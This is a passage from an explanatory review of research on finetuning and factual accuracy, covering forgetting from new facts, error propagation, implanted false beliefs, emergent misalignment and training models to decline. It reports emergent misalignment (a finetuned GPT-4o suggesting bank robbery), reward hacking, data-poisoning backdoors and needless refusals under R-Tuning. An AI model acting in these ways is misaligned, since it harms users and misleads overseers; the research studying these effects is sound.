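Gekhman and colleagues used only one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They defined a hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly before finetuning.

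They sorted questions in much the same way, then kept only the unknown and highly known ones. The finetuning set had 8,000 of each. The questions asked which country a place is in, what a country's capital is, and which language or country a creative work comes from. To measure how much the model forgot, they used a separate group of highly known questions that were not in the finetuning set.

In the first one or two passes, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the question-and-answer format. It answered nearly all the known training questions correctly and 93 per cent of the held-out ones. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell to 78 per cent. The decline stopped once the model had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out, held-out accuracy stayed stable, ending at 95.8 per cent, so the unknown facts caused the loss rather than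 finetuning itself.

The two larger models scored 11 to 12 points lower than when trained on known facts alone. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less securely. On maybe-known facts, it fell by about 21 points in the smallest model and by 18 or 19 in the larger ones.

Leaving out unknown facts also reduced accuracy on weakly known ones. In the smallest model, that accuracy fell from about 16 per cent to 4 or 5 per cent after training on highly known facts alone, but only to about 14 per cent after training on the mixture. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising easy recall may make harder facts even harder to recall.

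### Learned guessing, limited capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compare three possible causes of this forgetting. One is learned guessing. Finetuning rewards the model for answering every question, including those it had no way to answer, so it may learn to answer even when it doesn't know. If this is the cause, the damage should be similar whatever the new facts are about.

Another explanation is limited capacity. If the model has little room left, new facts will displace old ones, and the damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever their subject.

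The remaining possibility is interference. A model represents similar things in overlapping ways, so an update about one city may change what the model outputs about another. If so, the loss of accuracy should depend on how closely the new names resemble names the model has already learned.

To separate these explanations, the researchers invented locations and assigned each one to a real country. They made some names by combining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and gave other locations random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both cases used the same kinds of questions and countries, and the number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to a million. Because these facts were fictional, the experiment tests the effect of new information, not of true information specifically.

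The model learned all the new facts in every condition. Accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like locations, but by only about 4 with a million random identifiers, a drop Kaplan and colleagues describe as near zero. This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the main cause, since the model could store a million additional facts with little loss of accuracy. It also counts against learned guessing, because both datasets trained the model to give answers it could not have known.

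The researchers then made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like string with pieces of random identifiers. Before any finetuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of these names and those of real cities, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction.

| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy after 10,000 facts |
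|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting therefore increased steadily with similarity. The answers had little effect on it. When the researchers replaced the countries with invented names or random labels, finetuning on a million name-like locations still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and finetuning on a million identifiers still lowered it by about 4.

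Learned guessing may still contribute, because a model could learn to guess only when it sees an identifier, while a habit it learned from name-like strings would spread more easily to real names. Changes inside the model are more direct evidence of interference. Its representations of held-out places shifted by about 5 per cent while it learned the format, whichever names the researchers used. They then stopped shifting with identifiers, but went on to shift by about 11 per cent with name-like strings.

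### A model of interference

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as an associative memory, which links a vector for each subject to a vector for its answer. Suppose the model learns that a new subject $j$ has the answer $a_j$. This changes the score of any answer $y$ for a stored subject $h$ by approximately

$$\Delta s_y(h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\;\langle k_j,k_h\rangle.$$

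The vectors $k$ represent subjects and the vectors $u$ represent answers. $\bar u_j$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions, and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. Angle brackets denote the overlap between two vectors. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the overlap between the vectors for Bergadena and Milan. If enough such changes raise the score of "Greece" above that of "Italy", the model gives the wrong country for Milan.

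For $M$ new facts, the theory predicts that the risk of forgetting grows with $M$ times the average squared overlap. It correctly predicts that more facts and more similar names each do more damage, but not which of the two matters more. With the similarities in the table, a million identifiers have a total squared overlap of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like strings, the total cannot exceed 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but accuracy fell by about 4 points with the identifiers and 10.3 with the name-like strings. The similarity scores may include features that all text shares and that have little to do with recall. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative.

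### Shared wording and unfamiliar types of fact

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that similar wording can spread errors too. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of them through further pretraining and withheld the other 1,000. They then finetuned the model on questions about these people.

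When every finetuning question about one attribute, such as universities, concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. Even a few of these questions lowered accuracy considerably if the set had no questions about the same attribute for known people. The overall share of new facts can therefore be misleading, because a mostly familiar set may still do harm if all its questions about universities are new to the model.

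Dang and colleagues also trained the model on reasoning tasks and tested it on variants of them. Performance fell by 16.6 per cent on variants with similar words but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 per cent on variants with the same meaning in different words. They found that the finetuned model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words, which would explain why it made more errors when the wording was similar.

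However, this shift of attention can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers constrained the model's attention during training, it made fewer errors on real Wikidata questions, although its attention to the names in those questions fell even further. They attribute this further fall to the constraint, which also blocks the increase in attention that known facts normally produce.

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a related effect called priming, in which a model applies a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. The probability the model gave the fact's key words before training predicted the amount of priming. Two changes to the training method reduced priming by 50 to 95 per cent.

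### Training only part of the model

Developers often want a model to learn a task without learning new facts from the examples. Kaplan and colleagues achieved this by training only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. They froze the rest of the model, including the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge.

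Training only the attention layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model taught it the format but just 1 per cent of the new facts, and it kept a held-out accuracy of 93.1 per cent. Training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. Across all the parts tested, the amount of forgetting closely tracked the number of new facts the model learned.

The paper is inconsistent about how much of the attention layers developers can safely train. Its figures show that training all the attention weights works well for the smallest model, but for the larger models the paper says that only one of the four sets of attention weights should change.

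### Self-distillation

If a model does need to learn new facts, developers can use self-distillation, which penalises it for moving away from its own earlier outputs. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format. They saved a frozen copy as the "teacher" and then trained the model on the full set with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{distill}},\qquad L_{\text{distill}}=\tau^2\sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}.$$

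$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the model being trained give to token $v$. The second term, which the software averages over all token positions, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. The temperature $\tau$, which controls how concentrated both distributions are on their most likely tokens, was 0.5.

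The table compares self-distillation with other methods. LoRA, a common finetuning method, uses less memory and compute because it trains small added matrices instead of the model's own weights.

| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
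| Standard training without unknown facts | none in the set | 95.8% |

Self-distillation reduced the fall in held-out accuracy from about 15 points to about 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Penalising changes to the weights was much less effective and left held-out accuracy at 80.9 per cent.

Matching the teacher seems to help because it preserves the relative probabilities of plausible answers. In a test with 10,000 name-like locations, matching the teacher on only its 76 most probable tokens at each position worked as well as matching it on the whole vocabulary, while matching it on 76 random tokens did not help.

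Another option is to add known facts, but their timing matters. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), mixing old data into finetuning reduced how much knowledge was lost by the end but did not prevent an initial drop. Dang and colleagues instead trained on the unknown facts first and the known facts last. When known facts made up 20 per cent of the data, accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well.

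### A test on ordinary instruction data

Most finetuning sets contain few isolated questions about capitals. Kaplan and colleagues therefore finetuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where facts appear within longer instructions and answers. They tested it on 229 held-out factual questions that the base model answered well. They also used a Llama model to compare the Qwen model's answers to 200 instructions with reference answers.

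| Training | Answers preferred to the reference | Final factual accuracy | Fall from the peak of 86.9% | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% | – | – |
| Standard | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 points | +4.3 points |

Both remedies preserved more knowledge than standard training, though attention-only training produced somewhat less popular answers. Measured from the start, standard training lost 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 questions, so the 7.4-point drop overstates the harm.

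The peak of 86.9 per cent also came from standard training, after the third of five passes. Stopping there would have given higher factual accuracy than either remedy achieved at the end. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that most of the harm comes late in training. But one stopping point may not suit every task in a mixed set.

### Whether an example is safe depends on the model

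The evidence comes mainly from small models that give short answers without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters but used instruction data only at 1.5 billion, and Dang and colleagues checked their key findings at up to 32 billion. None of these studies tested the largest commercial models, which may have already learned more of the facts in a typical finetuning set. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the lost facts may still be in the weights but harder to retrieve.

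Checking that a finetuning example is true is not enough to show that it is safe, because its effect also depends on what the model has already learned. PaLM 2-S had not learned that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County, so a correct example about it could contribute to forgetting in that model. The same example would carry little risk for a model that had learned the fact in pretraining. False examples bring further problems.

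Developers would therefore have to sort a finetuning set again for each new base model. At 170 answers per question, sorting a set the size of Dolly would require generating about 2.6 million answers. The method also needs short answers that software can match against a reference. The wikiHow answers in LIMA average 1,811 tokens, and each may mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. Gekhman and colleagues leave adapting the method to long answers for future work, but note that Meta's developers tried to keep Llama 3's finetuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

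## What happens when a small finetuning set contains errors?

A false statement usually affects a model more in a small finetuning set than on a web page in the pretraining corpus. This is because training normally makes several passes through the finetuning set, few other examples contradict the error, and mistakes by one author or one generating model tend to be consistent. Finetuned models often repeat such errors. In some experiments, they also acted as if the false claims were true, or gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to the finetuning set.

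### Why errors in a small set have more influence

The finetuning loss doesn't include the pretraining text. Suppose 1,000 web pages state a fact correctly and three finetuning examples get it wrong. Those three examples would have made up 0.3 per cent of the relevant text in pretraining, but they make up all of it in finetuning, so the loss on them is lowest when the model gives the false claim a probability of 1. The 1,000 pages affect only the model's starting point and how far training has to move it.

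How much the errors change the model depends partly on the number of passes over the set. In three passes, the model trains on the three wrong examples nine times in total. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model learns most unfamiliar facts only after many passes. A false claim that contradicts nothing the model has learned is like any other unfamiliar fact, so the model will usually need many passes to learn it too.

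If one language model writes every answer in a finetuning set, it may make the same mistake each time a subject comes up. These repeated errors do not average out as scattered errors on the web do.

### Errors in a machine-written advice set

*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) estimates the error rate of a set of 2,676 conversations between students and a study-abroad adviser, all generated by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Software filled question templates with random countries, degrees and universities, so some questions were about programmes that do not exist, such as a master's in data science at Harvard Medical School. Gemini generated fictitious entry requirements for them. The set passed automatic checks of format, duplicates and length almost perfectly, but none of these checks compared claims with a reference.

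Hosen then drew 40 answers at random and had a language model look for factual errors, checking each disputed claim against an outside source. Eleven of the 40, or 27.5 per cent, contained at least one clear error (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 43 per cent). Including less certain cases, such as a wrong accreditation body, raised the count to 16, or 40 per cent. If the 27.5 per cent rate held for all 6,941 answers in the dataset, about 1,900 would contain a clear error.

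The interval covers only the sampling error from drawing 40 answers, not mistakes by the judge, a single model whose verdicts no person checked. If the true error rate were 12.5 per cent, a judge that caught 80 per cent of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the sound ones would flag 27.5 per cent of all answers on average. Hosen calls the estimate indicative. It is based on data from a fairly weak generator and careless templates, so other finetuning sets may have much lower error rates.

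To see what the errors did, Hosen finetuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, with three passes over 2,274 of the conversations. In a blind comparison of answers to 50 new questions, a judge model preferred the original model on 46 per cent of questions and the finetuned model on 18 per cent. Hosen checked some of the answers to which the judge gave different accuracy scores, and found four confident errors by the finetuned model on questions the original had answered correctly.

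All four errors had counterparts in the training set. According to one training answer, international students in Australia may be eligible for Medicare, the public health scheme, after more than 12 months in the country. The finetuned model made the same mistake but gave the period as six months, so it had learned the false idea without copying the sentence. In fact, these students are generally not eligible and must hold separate health cover as a visa condition.

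Hosen also measured how closely each model's answers resembled Gemini's answers to the same questions. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, the original model scored 0.098 and the finetuned model scored 0.161. The finetuned model had become more like Gemini, including in its mistakes, so this common type of test would not have revealed the damage.

Hosen plausibly blames the data, but the experiment had no control set with the errors corrected. True facts that are new to a model can also make it less accurate, so an error-free set might have caused some of the damage too.

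### Implanting a false fact on purpose

The adviser model repeated errors when asked about the same subjects, but it might not have used the false claims in other tasks or defended them when challenged. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested for both behaviors with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

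The researchers chose 24 false claims and, for each, prepared a description of a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. Language models then planned, wrote and revised news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in that world. For each claim, the researchers finetuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta chatbot model, on 40,000 of that claim's documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens, so each claim received about 20 million tokens, more than six times the estimated size of Dolly.

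The claims fell into four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the event |
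| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science |

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with system prompting and AlphaEdit. The system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, was written to be as convincing as possible. AlphaEdit directly changes selected weights to replace one fact with another.

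The first tests measured generality, meaning whether the model used the false claim in other tasks. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer matched the false temperature or the true one. Both synthetic documents and system prompts usually produced answers that matched the false claims, though less often for the egregious ones, while AlphaEdit performed poorly.

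Claims given in a system prompt were much less robust than claims taught by finetuning on documents. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text based on the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models given only a system prompt often gave up the claim. Models finetuned on documents mostly kept to it, except for some egregious claims, and often argued back with details from the documents.

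Longer reasoning did not help much either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens had a negligible effect, and the model changed its position in at most 10 per cent of cases. This may be because developers rarely train such models to question facts they have learned.

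In the last group of tests, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell ordinary true statements from false ones using the model's internal representations. In models finetuned on documents, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. The egregious claims were again the main exception.

A stricter test implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to find the false ones. The probes found most of them, but missed all the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before. Finding a false fact doesn't necessarily show that the model treats it as false. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have picked up on those.

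Plausible falsehoods behaved much like knowledge from pretraining, whereas blatant ones were brittle. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On most tests, the probability a model gave to the false answer before finetuning accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in how well finetuning instilled the claim.

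It is hard to settle whether a model believes such a claim in any stronger sense. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is difficult to attribute beliefs to language models, and that for current models the question may have no definite answer. They see much the same problem with finetuned models. So the findings of Slocum and colleagues are best read as describing what the models did and what the probes detected.

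### How many documents it takes

Slocum and colleagues found that models typically began to answer in line with a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it, or one to five million tokens. Few finetuning sets contain thousands of documents about the same false claim, and one wrong answer in Dolly is far less training data than that.

Repetition can partly make up for a small number of documents. When the researchers kept the length of training fixed but used fewer distinct documents, models learned the more plausible claims about as well as before. For an egregious claim, however, the share of answers consistent with it fell from 80 to 50 per cent when training used 2,000 documents repeated 20 times instead of 40,000 documents once each.

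Training on rewordings of a single description was enough to make the model repeat the claim when asked about it directly, but training on more varied documents made it much more likely to use the claim in other tasks. Several similar wrong answers in a finetuning set are therefore probably more likely to change the model's direct answer than its reasoning in other tasks.

Synthetic conversations worked as well as documents when the loss included both the request and the answer, but less well when it included only the answer, as is usual in finetuning. Belief increased when the documents agreed with one another and when they stated the claim clearly. Replacing well-known experts and institutions with invented ones made little difference. The effect of agreement fits the earlier evidence that consistent errors are the most harmful.

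### Labelling the errors as false

Labelling faulty examples does not always stop a model from learning their errors. Slocum and colleagues opened every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another version, the notice also explained which parts were false. Both versions lowered the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. The model could understand the notices, because it easily recognised the documents as false when asked whether to trust them.

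What the model learned about plausible claims carried over to questions that had no notice attached. The training objective does not require this, because a model could have achieved the same loss by predicting the false claim only in text that followed such a notice.

A different instruction did prevent the model from adopting the claims. The researchers trained it on conversations that began with a list of the false facts and an instruction to pretend that they were true. When they tested the model without this text, it gave the real facts. They suggest that it had learned to play a role, which left its ordinary answers unchanged. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document than in a conversation. If a developer knows of errors in a finetuning set, deleting them seems safer than adding a warning.

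### Effects beyond the subject of the errors

Training on one false fact can also make a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured the probability that Qwen3-8B gave to each of 24 real and 24 fictional things being real, and compared the two groups' averages. After synthetic document finetuning on a single false fact, the model separated the groups less well than the original model did. Its scores on three standard tests of ability hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed.

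Some errors cause emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on a narrow set of bad answers begins to give malicious or unethical ones on other subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, credit its discovery to Betley and colleagues, who finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

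Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether wrong advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions each on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor.

Researchers finetuned separate copies of GPT-4o on sets of correct and incorrect advice, then asked each copy 44 questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of incorrect advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did, so finetuning alone was not the cause. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme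 and counterfeiting.

Other researchers have found the effect in open models. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of its answers remained coherent. Their training sets contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama 3.3 70B from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The same training lowered the model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

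### Why bad advice might spread

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the misalignment by comparing GPT-4o's internal state before and after finetuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the internal state into many features, some of which people can interpret. The most important feature for misalignment was strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the finetuned copies less misaligned.

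One explanation resembles the earlier proposal that models group authors into personas. Pretraining text contains many characters who give bad advice. Finetuning on wrong answers makes the model more like these characters, because resembling them makes the wrong answers more probable. The characters also behave badly in other ways, so the finetuning affects the model's answers on other subjects too.

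Malice and inaccuracy seem to be partly separate. Increasing the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, whereas increasing a feature linked to sarcasm and satire did. A developer who tested only for malicious answers might therefore miss a loss of accuracy.

### Harmless errors that the model can recognise

Wrong medical or legal advice can hurt people, so it might have these effects because it is harmful rather than because it is false. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues tested this in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) with harmless errors in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules. They sorted wrong answers into five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, for example, the mildest error placed it in Madrid and the most extreme had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

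They then finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level. With mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent at the mildest level to over 60 per cent at the most extreme. In all four subjects, misalignment tended to be higher when the original model had given the wrong answers a lower probability. The finetuned models wrote wrong answers but still gave the right ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

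A second experiment changed one fact at a time, using 12 recent events that the model already knew about. For each false outcome, the researchers had a model write answers for two training sets. For the first set, they only told it to assert the false outcome, and for the second, they described a world in which the outcome had really happened. They removed these instructions before training. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

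A probe measured how strongly each finetuned model still represented the original fact as true. Among models finetuned on sets that only asserted the falsehood, those with higher scores were more misaligned (a correlation of 0.96, excluding one exception). A model that fully adopts a falsehood may therefore behave better on other subjects than one that repeats it while still representing it as false.

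This evidence is only suggestive, because the two kinds of set also differed in wording, and the researchers tested only Qwen and Gemma models and one finetuning method. It also seems to conflict with the OpenAI results, in which subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Part of the difference may come from scoring, because Wang and colleagues classified absurd or satirical answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors produced more of these answers.

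*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking, or gaming a test instead of doing the task properly, as compatible with good behaviour. The training did not prevent the misalignment that learning to reward hack can cause, which shows a limit of implanted beliefs.

Screening for harmful content would not catch harmless errors of this kind, so a developer would have to check the facts to find them. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2 per cent of the examples in any of the single-fact sets made by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, and a judge model flagged at most 1.2 per cent. Both flagged at least 76 per cent of the examples in sets of bad medical and financial advice.

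### Does clean data dilute the harm?

A developer who cannot find every error might add correct examples instead. Wang and colleagues tested mixtures of correct and wrong answers, each containing 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong in the health advice data, and when three-quarters were insecure in the code data. The toxic persona feature was more active even when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the model's answers showed no misalignment at that level.

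The adviser set also had faults in around a quarter of its answers. But Hosen did not test the model finetuned on it for misalignment, and an answer with one mistaken detail differs from deliberately wrong advice. When Wang and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on ordinary text written by people, they found mild misalignment only alongside some incoherence. Accidental errors may therefore be less likely than deliberate ones to cause misalignment.

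Adding ordinary conversations to the finetuning set can reduce emergent misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models, each finetuned on a set that was half ordinary chat and half bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to do extreme sports. Five showed negligible emergent misalignment. The sixth, a Qwen model trained on the financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18 per cent of the time, plus or minus 8 points.

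Diluting bad examples with clean data is less reliable if the bad examples have something in common. It did little to weaken the trigger phrases that Souly and colleagues used. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can even make the harm worse. Their poisoned examples had little effect alone, but mixing in clean examples of the same task created a hidden backdoor, a behaviour that appears mainly in response to a particular cue.

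This happened when the poisoned examples shared a feature that the clean ones lacked, such as a name in the request. Clarke and colleagues suggest that without clean examples, the training data does not show whether the unwanted behaviour goes with the task or with the feature. Clean examples of the same task without the feature indicate that it goes with the feature. Unrelated instruction data alone did not produce the effect.

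Answers from one faulty generator could well share a stock phrase or a format that better answers lack. Adding the better answers might then teach the model to make the errors only when that feature appears, though nobody seems to have tested this with ordinary factual mistakes. A developer who trains on a suspicious batch alone and finds no effect cannot assume it will be harmless in the full set.

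## Can training on the truth repair a false belief, and can tests show it?

If a model outputs falsehoods, developers can train it further to answer more accurately or to decline questions it would get wrong. Both approaches can greatly reduce the number of false claims. It is harder to show that a false belief is gone, because a model can answer a direct question correctly and still make wrong decisions that depend on the same fact. Tests of factual accuracy also have errors in their answer keys.

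### Preferring the answer whose claims check out

Finetuning on accurate text can make a model less factual. *FLAME* (2024) describes a pilot study in which a model wrote more accurate biographies using retrieved documents than it did from memory. Finetuning on the more accurate biographies produced a less factual model. The retrieved documents probably contained facts the model had never learned, so the result fits the evidence that learning unfamiliar facts disturbs stored ones.

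Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had already avoided this problem in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) by using only answers the model wrote itself. They had a small Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into individual claims, and another model checked every claim against Wikipedia. For each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred answer. This gives up to 45 pairs per person, or about 13,000 in all, without any human checking. Professional fact-checkers in an earlier project needed nine minutes per biography, so checking all 2,960 biographies by hand would have taken about 440 hours.

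The model then learned from the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which lowers the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right).$$

Here $y_w$ is the more accurate answer and $y_l$ is the less accurate one. $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ limits how far $\pi$ moves from $\pi_0$. The loss falls when the more accurate answer becomes more probable relative to the less accurate one. Unlike the ordinary finetuning loss, it uses both answers.

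The error rate was 58 per cent lower than that of Llama-2-chat, Meta's own chatbot version of the model, for biographies of new people and 40 per cent lower for medical questions. However, the test used the same claim-checking procedure as the training, and all the people in the test had Wikipedia articles.

Tian and colleagues also tried a version that needs no reference. It turns each claim into a question, asks the model 20 times, and scores the claim by the share of answers that agree. This should discourage guesses, which tend to vary. But a model that has learned a popular misconception may give the same wrong answer all 20 times. The claim would then get a perfect score, and the method could reinforce the misconception.

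Later work has produced larger gains. Ordinary preference data sometimes ranks a fluent false answer above a plainer true one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, swap the two answers in such pairs so that the true one is preferred, and give more weight to pairs in which only one answer is factual. The hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 42.4 to 8.4 per cent.

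A model can also raise its accuracy score by saying less or by changing the subject. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) measured this with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and six sets of questions that call for long answers. Software checked the claims by searching the web, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than the original model's.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original's |
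|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Finetuning on its most accurate answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| The same, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Rewarding accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Rewarding accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Finetuning alone cut detail by a quarter. The model with the best scores for accuracy and detail gave the least popular answers, because it padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said he practised immigration law and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance solved most of this problem, but almost a third of the claims still lacked support. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results.

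### Teaching a model to decline

Developers can instead train a model to decline questions it cannot answer. An early method, R-Tuning, replaces the answers to such questions in the finetuning set with "I don't know", as Gekhman and colleagues also did. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a version of R-Tuning as a baseline, replacing the answer to a question if all 256 of the model's own answers were wrong.

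Their own method uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The algorithm compares several answers to the same question and makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. When a model was trained with a reward of −1 for declining as well, declining was never rewarded more than a wrong answer, and the model soon almost stopped declining.

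The abstract of *TruthRL* reports that hallucinations fell from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent, but the model could consult retrieved documents in that test. The table shows average results on four sets of questions answered without retrieval, so the results depend only on what the models learned in training.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
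| Finetuning on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Finetuning on reference answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Finetuning on the reference answers made both models worse. They stopped declining to answer altogether, and the Llama model also gave fewer right answers. R-Tuning prevented many errors, but the Qwen model lost more than half of its right answers, so many of its refusals were probably needless. TruthRL prevented errors with a much smaller loss of right answers. With TruthRL, the Llama model gave about 30 fewer wrong answers for every right answer it lost, compared with fewer than two under R-Tuning.

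A developer can make a model more cautious by increasing the penalty for errors. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for scoring benchmarks to train models. It suggests a penalty of 1 point for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 99 per cent likely to be right.

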